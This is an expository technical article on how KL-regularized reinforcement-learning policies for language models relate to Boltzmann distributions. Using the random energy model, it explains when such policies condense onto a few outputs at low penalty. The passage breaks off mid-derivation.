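# Condensation of Boltzmann-weighted distributions onto a few outputs at low temperature

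## The exponential weighting shared by statistical physics and KL-regularized policies

A Boltzmann distribution gives each state of a system a probability that falls exponentially as the state's energy rises, and the temperature sets how steeply. Statistical physicists use it to describe gases, magnets and glasses. The same formula appears when developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when a reward function scores them highly. The standard method subtracts from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the model's original distribution over outputs. The policy (a probability distribution over outputs) that maximizes reward minus this penalty is a Boltzmann distribution, with reward in place of negative energy and the penalty's weight in place of temperature.

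A Boltzmann-weighted distribution can spread over very many outputs or place much of its probability on a few. Physicists call the second case condensation, and in some models it begins abruptly at a specific temperature above zero. The evidence on whether a KL-regularized policy does the same as developers weaken the KL penalty varies greatly in strength. Theorems cover rewards that are independent random numbers. Calculations and simulations extend the argument to finite samples and less regular rewards, and experiments test it on trained language models, where nobody can list all the outputs and their rewards.

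### Energy, temperature and entropy

Suppose a system has finitely many states x, each with an energy E(x). At temperature T the Boltzmann distribution is

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(−E(x)/T),

where exp(a) means e to the power a and the sum runs over all states. Z, the partition sum, makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels from the ratio of any two probabilities, so that ratio depends only on the energy difference divided by the temperature. Mézard and Montanari (2007), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, the opening of a textbook draft, give the example of particles in a bottle at room temperature, where energy is weight times height. A water molecule is 1.000014 times as likely to be near the bottom as 20 centimetres higher up. For a tobacco mosaic virus, some two million times heavier, the ratio is 1.4 × 10¹². The energy difference grew two-million-fold, and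 the odds went from practically even to a trillion to one.

At very high temperature, every state is about equally likely, whatever its energy. As T goes to zero, all the probability moves to the state of lowest energy, or is split equally among the lowest-energy states if several tie.

Between these extremes, the useful measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x). All logarithms here are natural, so its unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69 nats, and M equally likely outcomes have log M. Conversely, e to the power H is roughly the number of outcomes that a distribution typically produces. Mézard and Montanari cite guessing experiments that put the entropy of English near 1.3 bits, or 0.9 nats, per letter. A 500-letter passage then has an entropy of about 450 nats, which corresponds to some 10¹⁹⁵ typical passages.

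Among all distributions, the Boltzmann distribution at temperature T maximizes average negative energy plus T times entropy, so T sets the weight of entropy relative to energy. *Inference and statistical physics* (2021), a post on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, presents this as the variational principle behind the formula.

A language model does not start from a state of indifference between outputs, however, so the machine-learning version needs a measure of distance from a given starting distribution. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a base policy π0 over the outputs y,

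KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)).

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average of log(π/π0) over outputs drawn from π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It isn't symmetric, so it is a distance only in a loose sense. Moving all the probability onto an output with a base probability of 0.05 gives a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats. If π0 is uniform over M outputs, the KL divergence equals log M − H(π), so penalizing it is equivalent to rewarding entropy. This special case gives the ordinary Boltzmann distribution.

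### The optimum of reward minus λ times KL

Let R(y) be the reward of output y and let λ, the penalty coefficient, be a positive number. The quantity to maximize over all policies π is

J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − λ KL(π‖π0).

Without the penalty the answer is immediate. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, a policy that maximizes expected reward alone places all its probability on the single best output, or on the best few if they tie, and this remains so with perfect exploration and a perfectly accurate reward. With the penalty, the optimum follows from a short piece of algebra, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out in two lines. Write R(y) as λ log exp(R(y)/λ) and merge the two sums:

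J(π) = −λ Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π0(y) exp(R(y)/λ)) ].

The denominator inside the logarithm is positive but does not add up to 1 over the outputs. Its sum is the partition sum, Z = Σ π0(y) exp(R(y)/λ). Dividing by Z turns it into a proper distribution, the tilted policy

p(y) = π0(y) exp(R(y)/λ) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖p).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = p, so the tilted policy is the unique maximizer and the maximum is λ log Z. The only assumption about the rewards is that Z is finite, which a finite set of outputs guarantees.

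Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the exponential form to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 and to Ziebart's 2010 work on entropy-regularized learning, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, state that the reward acts as negative energy in the physics formula and that the reference model supplies the base measure, which is the weight each state has before energy is taken into account. Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and exp(R(y)/λ) as the evidence.

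The tilted policy p is the optimum over all distributions, but training may not reach it, so statements about p apply to a trained model only to the extent that training approaches p. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the model can represent only some distributions, maximizing J amounts to finding the one among them with the smallest KL(π‖p). By the last formula for J, a policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly λ KL(π‖p), so when λ is small, a policy can be nearly optimal and still far from p. With λ = 0.001, for example, a policy with KL(π‖p) = 10 nats is only 0.01 below the maximum.

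For comparing two outputs a and b, Z drops out again, and the logarithm of their probability ratio is

log(p(a)/p(b)) = log(π0(a)/π0(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/λ.

The penalty coefficient λ acts only on the second term. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw several consequences from this formula. If two outputs have equal base probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at λ = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the better one is e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as probable. If two outputs have equal rewards, their probability ratio is the same as under π0 for every λ, so weakening the penalty never makes a correct but rare answer more likely relative to an equally correct common one. If the rarer output has the higher reward, the two are equally probable at exactly one λ. In one of their simulations, two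 high-reward outputs have base log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 and rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, so they should be equally probable at λ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The optimized policy did switch from the first output to the second between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10.

The tilted policy depends on the reward R and the coefficient λ only through the ratio R/λ. Doubling both leaves the policy unchanged, so whether a coefficient such as 0.05 is large or small depends on the scale of the rewards.

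### Two meanings of β

Below, λ is always the weight on the KL penalty and acts as the temperature, energy is minus reward, and M is the number of available outputs. Published notation varies. Physicists, including Mézard and Montanari, write β for the inverse temperature 1/T. Korbak and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues, and Tan and Hong write β for the weight on the KL penalty, which is the temperature itself. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a course on post-training, Lambert introduces the weight as λ but notes that people often write it as β in practice.

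Some machine-learning papers also follow the physicists' convention, in which β is the inverse temperature. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/β, and in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) β = 0 gives the reference model and β → ∞ gives pure reward maximization. Dymetman uses λ for the inverse temperature. Depending on the paper, a low β can mean either a weak KL penalty or an overwhelming one, so carrying a threshold from one paper to another requires checking whether β multiplies or divides the KL term.

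### Four outputs at three temperatures

The table shows an example with four outputs, where the base policy favours the ones with the lowest rewards. The last rows give the mean reward, the KL divergence from the base policy, and the participation ratio, Y = Σ p(y)², which is the probability that two independent samples are the same output. Y is 1/k for a uniform distribution over k outputs, so 1/Y serves as an effective number of outputs.

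| | Base policy | Reward | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.341 | 0.089 | 0.00000002 |
| Output B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.281 | 0.0003 |
| Output C | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.228 | 0.382 | 0.052 |
| Output D | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.948 |
| Participation ratio Y | 0.365 | | 0.291 | 0.295 | 0.901 |
| Mean reward | 0.320 | | 0.444 | 0.694 | 0.989 |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | | 0.063 | 0.583 | 2.731 |

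At λ = 1, for instance, the unnormalized weight of output D is 0.05 × e¹ = 0.136, the four weights sum to Z = 1.464, and the probability of D is 0.136/1.464 = 0.093. The last two rows follow from Z. The mean reward is the derivative of log Z with respect to 1/λ, and the KL divergence is the mean reward divided by λ, minus log Z. At λ = 0.3, the KL divergence is 0.694/0.3 − log 5.649 = 0.583.

As λ falls, the most probable output changes from A to B to C to D, with crossings at λ = 0.98, 0.43 and 0.18 according to the log-ratio formula. The participation ratio Y first drops from 0.365 to about 0.29, because a moderate tilt moves probability from common, low-reward outputs to rare, high-reward ones, which makes the distribution more even. Y climbs towards 1 only when the reward term dominates the base probabilities.

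### Why a small λ on a finite set is not condensation

On any fixed finite set with a single best output, the tilted policy tends to that output as λ goes to zero. Mézard and Montanari call the corresponding statement about energies elementary. Once λ is small compared with the gap between the best reward and the second best, the other outputs have negligible probability. There is no transition at any particular λ, so the last column is not an example of condensation.

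Condensation concerns a different limit, in which λ stays fixed at a positive value and the number of outputs M grows without bound. The policy condenses if a finite number of outputs keeps a share of the probability that does not vanish in this limit. The participation ratio Y detects this because it is at most the largest single probability and at least that probability's square, so Y stays away from zero exactly when the most probable output keeps a non-vanishing share. With only four outputs, Y is always at least 1/4, so the test is uninformative.

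A case with one good output shows how much the order of the limits matters. Let M outputs have equal base probability, one with reward 1 and the others with reward 0, and take λ = 0.05 as in the last column. The good output then has a relative weight of e²⁰, about 490 million. Its probability is 99.8 per cent among a million outputs, 33 per cent among a billion, and 0.05 per cent among a trillion. For it to have half the probability, λ must be about 1/log M, which shrinks as M grows. More generally, if the base policy is uniform and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can have a probability above exp(1/λ)/M. At fixed λ this bound goes to zero as M grows, so the distribution never condenses. A trained model that repeats itself, usually called mode collapse, may thus have a λ that is small for its number of outputs, or may not have reached its tilted policy.

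For condensation to occur, the spread of the rewards has to grow along with log M. A physical system of N two-valued particles has 2ᴺ states, so log M is proportional to N, and the energy differences between states commonly grow in proportion to N too. Derrida's random energy model has this scaling and freezes at a positive temperature. The number of possible passages of text also grows exponentially with length, but there is no evident reason for a reward model's score for a passage to grow with its length.

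By the entropy figure above, a typical 500-letter passage has a base probability near e⁻⁴⁵⁰. If all other passages have reward 0, one such passage needs a reward of about 450λ to gather half of the probability. At λ = 0.05, which Lambert gives as the setting in the open-instruct training code, that is a reward of 22.5. At the λ = 0.001 of GX-Chen and colleagues it is 0.45, which is possible with a reward that runs from 0 to 1. Real rewards also vary among the other passages, so condensation depends on how many outputs have rewards close to the best one's, and on how quickly the number of outputs grows as the reward falls.

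## Proof of a freezing point for independent Gaussian rewards

The simplest model in which condensation occurs has random rewards. The base policy gives each of M outputs probability 1/M, and each output's reward is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The choice of mean doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the tilted policy unchanged. If σ² grows in proportion to log M, the policy freezes at a positive penalty coefficient, λ_c = σ/√(2 log M). The derivation uses only the Gaussian density and a count of the outputs at each level of reward.

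### A solvable stand-in for spin glasses

Spin glasses are metals in which magnetic atoms sit at random positions. In a simplified description, each magnetic atom has a spin of +1 or −1, and each pair has a lower energy either when its spins are equal or when they are opposite, depending on the distance between the atoms. No arrangement of spins gives every pair its lower energy, so many very different arrangements have close to the lowest possible energy.

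In *Contributions to Random Energy Models*, Jana (2007) traces the mathematical theory to two models from 1975. In the Edwards-Anderson model only neighbouring spins interact, while in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model every pair does. N spins have 2ᴺ configurations, and the energy of a configuration is a sum of randomly drawn interactions. Configurations that agree on most spins also share most of the terms in the sum, so their energies are correlated, which makes both models hard to solve.

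Derrida (1980), in *The Random Energy Model*, started from two properties of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model with a large number N of spins. The energy of any one configuration is Gaussian, and the energies of two configurations that agree on exactly half of their spins are independent. He kept the Gaussian distribution and made all 2ᴺ energies independent, which he described as a crude approximation to more realistic models. His estimates of the lowest energy of spin glasses with short-range interactions were within 10 per cent of the true values. He gave the solution and a short derivation in 1980, and the full calculation in 1981.

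If a language model's outputs had independent rewards, changing one word of a passage would give the passage an unrelated reward. Reward functions do not behave like that, so the independent-reward model is a crude approximation here too.

### Counting the outputs at each level of reward

Among M independent draws, the expected number of rewards in a narrow interval around r is M times the Gaussian density at r times the width of the interval. The logarithm of this number is

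s(r) = log M − r²/(2σ²),

apart from terms that become negligible beside log M as M grows. It falls to zero at

r_c = σ√(2 log M).

The expected number of outputs is a positive power of M below this edge and less than one above it. Among a million outputs, for example, one expects about 1,350 rewards above 3σ, 32 above 4σ, 0.29 above 5σ and 0.001 above 6σ. The formula puts the edge at 5.26σ, which is somewhat too high because the neglected terms still matter at this size. Bovier and Kurkova, in *Rigorous results on some simple spin glass models*, give a more precise expression for the level above which one expects a single output. It subtracts σ(log log M + log 4π)/(2√(2 log M)) from r_c, which gives 4.77σ for a million outputs.

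These are expected numbers, while a policy has one particular set of rewards. Derrida's main step was to show that the actual counts hardly differ from the expected ones. Where the expected number n is large, the actual number differs from it by about √n, a negligible fraction of n. Where the expected number is far below one, almost every draw of the rewards has no output there. He therefore set the actual count equal to the expected count below the edge and to zero above it.

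### Where the tilted policy puts its probability

With a uniform base policy, the partition sum is Z = (1/M) Σ exp(R(y)/λ). Outputs with rewards near r contribute about exp(s(r) + r/λ)/M to Z. The exponent is of order log M, so for large M nearly all of Z comes from outputs with rewards near the r that maximizes s(r) + r/λ, and the tilted policy puts nearly all its probability on those outputs.

Raising r by a small amount ε multiplies the weight of each output by exp(ε/λ) and the number of outputs by exp(−rε/σ²). The two effects balance at r = σ²/λ. As λ falls, this level rises, and it meets the edge when σ²/λ = σ√(2 log M), which gives the freezing point

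λ_c = σ/√(2 log M).

For any smaller λ, the balance point lies above the edge, where there are no outputs, so the policy stays at the edge, the best available level. In Derrida's geometric description, the inverse temperature is the slope of the entropy curve at the point the system occupies, and the inverse freezing temperature is the slope at the end of the curve.

The mean reward is the level that dominates the sum. The KL divergence from the base policy follows from the identity KL = (mean reward)/λ − log Z. To leading order in log M, the results are:

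| | λ above λ_c | λ below λ_c |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | σ²/λ | σ√(2 log M) |
| KL from the base policy | σ²/(2λ²) | log M |
| Maximum of reward minus λ times KL (= λ log Z) | σ²/(2λ) | σ√(2 log M) − λ log M |

Physicists usually report the free energy, which is minus the temperature times the logarithm of the partition sum without the factor 1/M. Here it equals −λ log Z − λ log M. Below the freezing point it is −σ√(2 log M), which does not depend on λ. This is why Derrida described the low-temperature system as completely frozen in its ground state, the state of lowest energy.

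If σ stays fixed while M grows, λ_c shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log M), and every fixed λ ends up above it.

### Freezing as the exhaustion of log M

The KL divergence takes a simpler form when λ is measured in units of the freezing point. Since σ² = 2λ_c² log M, the KL divergence above λ_c is

KL = (λ_c/λ)² log M.

With a uniform base policy, the KL divergence is at most log M, and a policy reaches this maximum only by putting all its probability on one output. Freezing occurs when the KL divergence reaches log M. The KL divergence is a quarter of log M at λ = 2λ_c and about half at λ = 1.4λ_c. For independent Gaussian rewards, the KL divergence and log M determine how close a tilted policy is to freezing, so σ is not needed.

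The entropy of the policy is log M − KL, so the policy typically produces about M raised to the power 1 − (λ_c/λ)² different outputs. With a million outputs and λ = 2λ_c, that is about 32,000. The policy rarely produces the other 97 per cent or so, yet it is far from condensed, because the number of outputs it typically produces grows without limit as a power of M. Bovier and Kurkova call a related effect somewhat paradoxical. If the outputs are sorted into a fixed number of equal groups without regard to their rewards, then for λ above λ_c the share of probability in each group converges to its share under the uniform distribution, although the policy uses only a vanishing fraction of each group.

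The participation ratio Y gives the same threshold. *The Random Energy Model* (Malatesta, 2025), a blog post that derives the transition step by step, uses the fact that squaring the weight exp(R/λ) is the same as halving λ, so the solution for Z also gives the numerator of Y. For λ above 2λ_c, Y shrinks as M to the power −(1 − 2(λ_c/λ)²). Between λ_c and 2λ_c, it shrinks as M to the power −2(1 − λ_c/λ)². Both exponents are negative, and the second reaches zero at λ_c. Below λ_c, Y has a positive average in the limit, and a few outputs share most of the probability. At λ = 2λ_c with a million outputs, 1/Y is about 1,000, much less than the 32,000 above, because squaring the probabilities gives most of the weight to the most probable outputs.

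Suppose that the 10¹⁹⁵ or so typical passages of 500 letters were equally likely and had independent Gaussian rewards. Then log M is about 450 and λ_c is about σ/30, so at λ = 0.05 the policy would be frozen if the rewards had a standard deviation above about 1.5. This relies on a strong assumption, that the Gaussian formula holds out to the edge, 30 standard deviations above the mean. A reward confined to the range from 0 to 1 can satisfy it only if σ is at most about 1/30, which puts λ_c at about 0.001 or lower. Other tails change the freezing point and can change the kind of transition.

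### The same result in the physicists' units

Physics papers set M = 2ᴺ, so that log M = N log 2, and choose an energy variance proportional to N. The constant of proportionality varies. Derrida used a variance of NJ²/2, where J sets the strength of the interactions, because that is the variance in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. Mathematicians mostly use N, among them Bovier and Kurkova and Olivieri and Picco (1984), in *On the Existence of Thermodynamics for the Random Energy Model*. Malatesta uses NJ. Substituting each variance for σ² in the formula for λ_c gives the values in these papers:

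| | Variance σ² | Freezing temperature | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derrida | NJ²/2 | J/(2√log 2) ≈ 0.60J | −NJ√log 2 ≈ −0.83NJ |
| Olivieri and Picco; Bovier and Kurkova | N | 1/√(2 log 2) ≈ 0.85 | −N√(2 log 2) ≈ −1.18N |
| Malatesta | NJ | √(J/(2 log 2)) ≈ 0.85√J | −N√(2J log 2) ≈ −1.18N√J |

The papers in the second and third rows give the threshold as a critical inverse temperature, β_c, which is √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18 when the variance is N. The system is frozen when β is above β_c, which corresponds to λ below λ_c.

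With J = 1, Derrida's freezing temperature is 1/(2√log 2), or about 0.60. Bovier and Kurkova's partition sum includes the factor 1/M, as the tilted policy's does, so their formulas for log Z apply directly.

### Annealed and quenched averages

The formula log Z = σ²/(2λ²) has a much shorter derivation without counting. For a Gaussian reward, the expected value of exp(R/λ) is exactly exp(σ²/(2λ²)). Z is an average of M such terms, so its expected value over draws of the rewards, ⟨Z⟩, is also exp(σ²/(2λ²)) for any M. One can also replace the M outputs with a continuous Gaussian density of rewards. Multiplying this density by exp(r/λ) and normalizing moves its centre from 0 to σ²/λ, leaves its width unchanged and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²). These are the formulas for the unfrozen phase, but the derivation does not show that they stop applying at the freezing point.

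Physicists call log⟨Z⟩ the annealed average and ⟨log Z⟩ the quenched average. The names refer to the random parameters of a material. Jana explains that quenched parameters are fixed once and for all, while annealed parameters can change along with the system. A fixed reward function is quenched in this sense because its scores stay the same while the policy samples outputs, so the quenched average describes the policy. Jana once calls the limit of ⟨log Z⟩/N "annealed" in the thesis, contrary to the usual terminology. The annealed average is never smaller than the quenched one because the logarithm is concave.

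The two agree to leading order above the freezing point but differ below it. The following table shows this, with the mean reward given as a fraction of the best reward, r_c, and the KL divergence as a fraction of log M.

| λ/λ_c | Mean reward, typical draw | Mean reward, annealed | KL, typical draw | KL, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
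| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

In the last two rows the annealed formula gives a mean reward above the best reward and a KL divergence above its maximum, which are both impossible for a policy over M outputs. Take a million outputs with σ = 1, for which λ_c = 0.19, and set λ = 0.1. The annealed mean reward is 10, while the best of a million rewards is usually a little below 5. The chance that the draw includes a reward of 10 or more is about 8 in 10¹⁸, but Z is so large in those rare draws that they dominate the average ⟨Z⟩. The annealed value of log Z is 50. In a draw whose best reward is 4.8, the best output alone gives a log Z of 48 − 13.8, or about 34.

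The ratio of Z to ⟨Z⟩ tends to 1 for λ above λ_c and to 0 for λ below λ_c. Bovier and Kurkova show that it tends to 1/2 when λ equals λ_c. The tilted Gaussian is then centred on the edge, so half of its mass lies above the edge, where a typical draw has no outputs.

The average becomes a less reliable estimate of Z even above the freezing temperature λ_c. Derrida calculated the averages of the powers Zⁿ for large N and found that each changes behaviour at √n λ_c. The variance of Z, which depends on ⟨Z²⟩, thus becomes large compared with ⟨Z⟩² below about 1.4λ_c. An expansion of log Z around log⟨Z⟩ involves all the powers, and it diverges at every temperature. Derrida concluded that the counts of energy levels are easier to work with than the powers of Z, because all the moments of the counts change behaviour at the same energy. Bovier and Kurkova found that above 2λ_c, the fluctuations of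 log Z from one draw of the rewards to another follow a Gaussian distribution in the limit. Between λ_c and 2λ_c they do not, because the largest few terms of the sum affect them, although Z still stays close to its average.

The annealed formula also gives a negative entropy at low temperature, which shows that it fails there. Bouchaud and Mézard (1997), in *Universality Classes for Extreme Value Statistics*, solve the model with the replica method, a non-rigorous way to derive ⟨log Z⟩ from the averages of Zⁿ by letting n go to zero. One can think of Zⁿ as the partition sum of n copies of the system with the same energies. If the copies all occupy different states, the method reproduces the annealed result, with an entropy per spin of log 2 − 1/(4T²) in Derrida's units with J = 1. This entropy is zero at T = 0.60 and negative below it, which is impossible for a probability distribution over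 discrete states. Bouchaud and Mézard then let groups of copies share a state and obtain the frozen phase, with the same freezing temperature as the counting argument.

Annealed and typical values can also differ in kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of width h on each data point and estimates the density at a location by averaging the bumps there. With Gaussian bumps, this average is a partition sum in which the squared distance to a data point acts as the energy and h² as the temperature. In *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, Biroli and Mézard (2024) simulated 100,000 data sets, each with only 164 Gaussian points in 51 dimensions. At h = 3, the logarithm of the estimate clustered around the logarithm of its average. At h = 0.9, below the freezing width of about 1.37 that their theory predicts for this ratio of log sample size to dimension, it clustered around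 a value different from the logarithm of the average, because rare data sets dominated the average.

### From a counting argument to theorems

Derrida's derivation replaces random counts by their expected values, and a proof has to show that the resulting errors are negligible. Olivieri and Picco credit the first rigorous treatment to Eisele, who in 1983 used large deviation theory, the study of exponentially rare events. He proved that the free energy per spin converges to Derrida's formula on average and in probability at every temperature. He could prove the stronger result, convergence for almost every draw of the energies, only above the freezing temperature. Olivieri and Picco extended the stronger result to every temperature.

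The proof follows the counting argument closely. It sets M = 2ᴺ and σ² = N, and divides the range of rewards from zero to the edge into a fixed number of intervals.

1. Suppose an interval lies entirely above the edge, so that its expected number of outputs shrinks exponentially in N. The probability that it contains any output is at most that expected number. The sum of these probabilities over all N is finite, so, by a standard result known as the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost every sequence of draws has no outputs there from some N onwards.

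2. Markov's inequality bounds the chance that a count is many times larger than expected. It shows that, from some N onwards, no interval below the edge has more outputs than expected by a factor that matters on the exponential scale. Z is therefore at most the number of intervals times the largest expected contribution, apart from small corrections. The fixed number of intervals adds only a constant to log Z, which vanishes after division by N.

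3. For a lower bound on Z it is enough to keep the one interval that contributes most. The variance of the number of outputs in an interval is at most its expected value, so where the expected value grows exponentially, the actual number is close to it with a probability very near one. Below the freezing point the best interval is the one just inside the edge.

The bounds meet as the intervals become narrower, so log Z/N converges to Derrida's formula. Little in the proof is specific to the Gaussian distribution, and Jana applies the same steps to a wide class of distributions. In each case, maximizing over only the levels at which the expected number of outputs is at least one gives the limit. He attributes this large-deviation solution of the Gaussian case to Dorlas and Wedagedera in 2001.

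The theorems apply to one fixed set of rewards, the case that matters for a policy. For almost every sequence of draws, the tilted policy's average reward and KL divergence follow the two columns of the first table. Draws that behave differently have vanishing probability.

According to Olivieri and Picco, the error in the limiting formula for log Z/N shrinks exponentially with N above the freezing point but is of order (log N)/N below it. In terms of M, the frozen formula overestimates log Z by about (λ_c/2λ)(log log M + log 4π), plus a random amount that does not grow with M, by a theorem given by Bovier and Kurkova for the fluctuations. For a million outputs at λ = λ_c/2, the frozen formula gives log Z = 41.4 and the correction is −5.2, so the formula is off by about an eighth before the random part is included.

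Later work studied the probabilities of individual outputs. In *A Mathematical Reformulation of Derrida's REM and GREM* (1987), Ruelle found that their large-system limit is universal. Bovier and Kurkova review the proof that these probabilities converge to a random limiting distribution below the freezing point.

### Why the transition is of second order

Physicists usually name the order of a transition after the lowest derivative of the free energy that jumps, so the transition in the random energy model is second order. The mean reward, which comes from the first derivative, is continuous at λ_c, where σ²/λ equals σ√(2 log M), but its slope jumps. As λ falls towards λ_c, the mean reward rises at a rate that reaches 2 log M per unit of λ, and just below λ_c the rate is zero. Derrida expressed this as the specific heat per spin, the rate at which the energy changes with temperature. It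 is J²/(2T²) in the unfrozen phase, rises to 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 at the freezing temperature, and is zero below it. Derrida contrasted this with the mean-field theory of ferromagnets, where the specific heat also jumps but is zero above the transition temperature.

The transition is second order by the usual convention because the second derivative is discontinuous. Olivieri and Picco call it third order, following the title of Eisele's paper. Bouchaud and Mézard call it second order in the thermodynamic sense and add that the Edwards–Anderson order parameter jumps. This parameter measures how similar two samples from the same frozen state are. In this model a frozen state is a single configuration, so the two samples are identical as soon as freezing begins. The participation ratio, however, grows continuously from zero.

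The specific heat corresponds to the variance of the reward among samples from the policy, which is the second derivative of log Z with respect to 1/λ. Above λ_c this variance is σ², the same as under the base policy, so weakening the penalty moves the distribution of sampled rewards upwards without narrowing it. Below λ_c, as Malatesta shows for the energies, the states with non-negligible weight lie within a distance of the lowest energy that does not grow with N. The sampled rewards therefore bunch just under the highest reward, and their variance stops growing with M.

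## How probability is shared among the surviving outputs

The leading-order count of outputs is too coarse to show how many outputs share the probability below the freezing point, or how unequal their shares are. That depends on the exact positions of the highest rewards. For a uniform base policy and independent Gaussian rewards, the limiting law involves σ, M and λ only through the ratio

μ = λ/λ_c,

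which is below 1 in the frozen phase.

### The spacing of the highest rewards

Let b be the reward level above which one expects exactly one output, about 4.8σ for a million outputs. Near b, the log-count s(r) has slope −1/λ_c, so the expected number of outputs above b + x is e^(−x/λ_c). This gives one output above b, about 2.7 above b − λ_c and about 20 above b − 3λ_c.

Each of the M outputs has only a tiny chance of a reward in a given narrow interval near b, so the number of rewards in the interval follows a Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of many independent rare events. The counts in separate intervals become independent as M grows, and a random set of points with these properties is called a Poisson process. Derrida and Mottishaw (2024), in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models*, derive the statistics of the frozen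 phase from a Poisson process whose density grows exponentially.

The probability that no reward exceeds b + x is exp(−e^(−x/λ_c)). This is the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many independent variables when their tails fall faster than any power. The best reward has a mean of b + 0.58λ_c and a standard deviation of 1.28λ_c. The gap between the best and second-best rewards has an exponential distribution with mean λ_c, and the following gaps have means λ_c/2, λ_c/3, and so on. Relative to λ_c, these gaps do not shrink as M grows. *Random free energies in spin glasses* (Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro, 1985) traces the dominance of a few states to this finite spacing of the lowest energy levels. At λ = λ_c/4, if the two best rewards differ by the average gap of λ_c, the best output is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as the runner-up.

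### From a power law to a few outputs

The tilted policy gives an output with reward b + x a weight of exp(x/λ), apart from a common factor that cancels when the weights are normalized. The weight exceeds z when x exceeds λ log z, and the expected number of such outputs is z^(−μ). The weights therefore have a power-law tail with exponent μ. Setting the expected number equal to k shows that the k-th largest weight is roughly k^(−1/μ).

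The sum of k^(−1/μ) over all k is finite only if μ is below 1. The largest terms then make up most of the sum, and adding a million lower-ranked outputs barely changes it. At μ = 0.5 the terms are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to 1.64, so the first term is 61 per cent of the total. If μ is above 1, the policy is in its unfrozen phase. The sum grows without limit as outputs are added, and the many outputs with lower rewards together have more weight than the few at the top.

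The same effect occurs in any sum of independent positive variables whose power-law tail has an exponent below 1, so that their average is infinite. Gradenigo and Bertin (2017), in *Participation ratio for constraint-driven condensation with superextensive mass*, compare it with another phenomenon that physicists call condensation, in which a conservation law fixes the total at a value proportional to the number of variables. With a fixed total, condensation requires an exponent above 1, and exactly one variable takes a macroscopic share, of predictable size. In a frozen policy, several outputs have macroscopic shares of random size.

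### The Poisson–Dirichlet law

As M grows, the joint distribution of the output probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, converges to the Poisson–Dirichlet law with parameters μ and 0. One can sample from this law directly by drawing the points of the Poisson process, converting each point x to a weight exp(x/λ), dividing the weights by their sum, and sorting the results.

Concetti and Franchini (2026), in *REM Universality and Poisson-Dirichlet Gibbs Weights for Linear Random Energy*, prove the convergence for a model with correlated energies, and their argument uses little beyond the Poisson process. If we keep only the outputs with rewards within a distance A of b, their relative probabilities depend continuously on the positions of finitely many points, so they converge when the points do. The chance that any output lies above b + A is about e^(−A/λ_c), which is negligible for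 large A. The outputs below b − A have an expected total weight proportional to the integral of exp(−x/λ + x/λ_c) from A upwards, where x is the distance below b. This integral diverges for λ above λ_c, but for λ below λ_c it is finite and vanishes as A grows, so the omitted outputs have negligible weight.

The law comes from the study of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. At low temperature this model has many "pure states", large groups of similar configurations that a large system cannot move between. In 1984 Mézard, Parisi, Sourlas, Toulouse and Virasoro used the replica method to calculate how these states share the probability, and found that the shares differ from one sample of the material to the next even in the limit of infinite size. Two papers published in March 1985 gave a simpler explanation. Mézard and colleagues showed that the replica solution is equivalent to giving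 the states independent random free energies with an exponential density and arranging the states in a hierarchy. Derrida and Toulouse (1985), in *Sample to sample fluctuations in the random energy model*, calculated every moment of the participation ratio Y for independent energies without using replicas, and recovered the replica results. The limiting distribution of Y depends on temperature, magnetic field and the other parameters only through its mean, so the random energy model is enough to calculate it.

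Ruelle's 1987 paper gave a mathematical description of the frozen phase, and physicists still call the phase's structure a Ruelle cascade. Concetti and Franchini state that the normalized weights follow the Poisson–Dirichlet law, relying on a 1997 paper by Pitman and Yor on a two-parameter family of such laws.

### The probability that several samples coincide

Let Y_k be the sum of the k-th powers of the output probabilities. It is the chance that k independent samples are all the same output, and Y₂ is the participation ratio Y. Gradenigo and Bertin outline a derivation of the average of Y_k that needs only the power-law tail of the weight distribution. Let the M weights have density Ax^(−1−μ) at large x, and let S be their sum.

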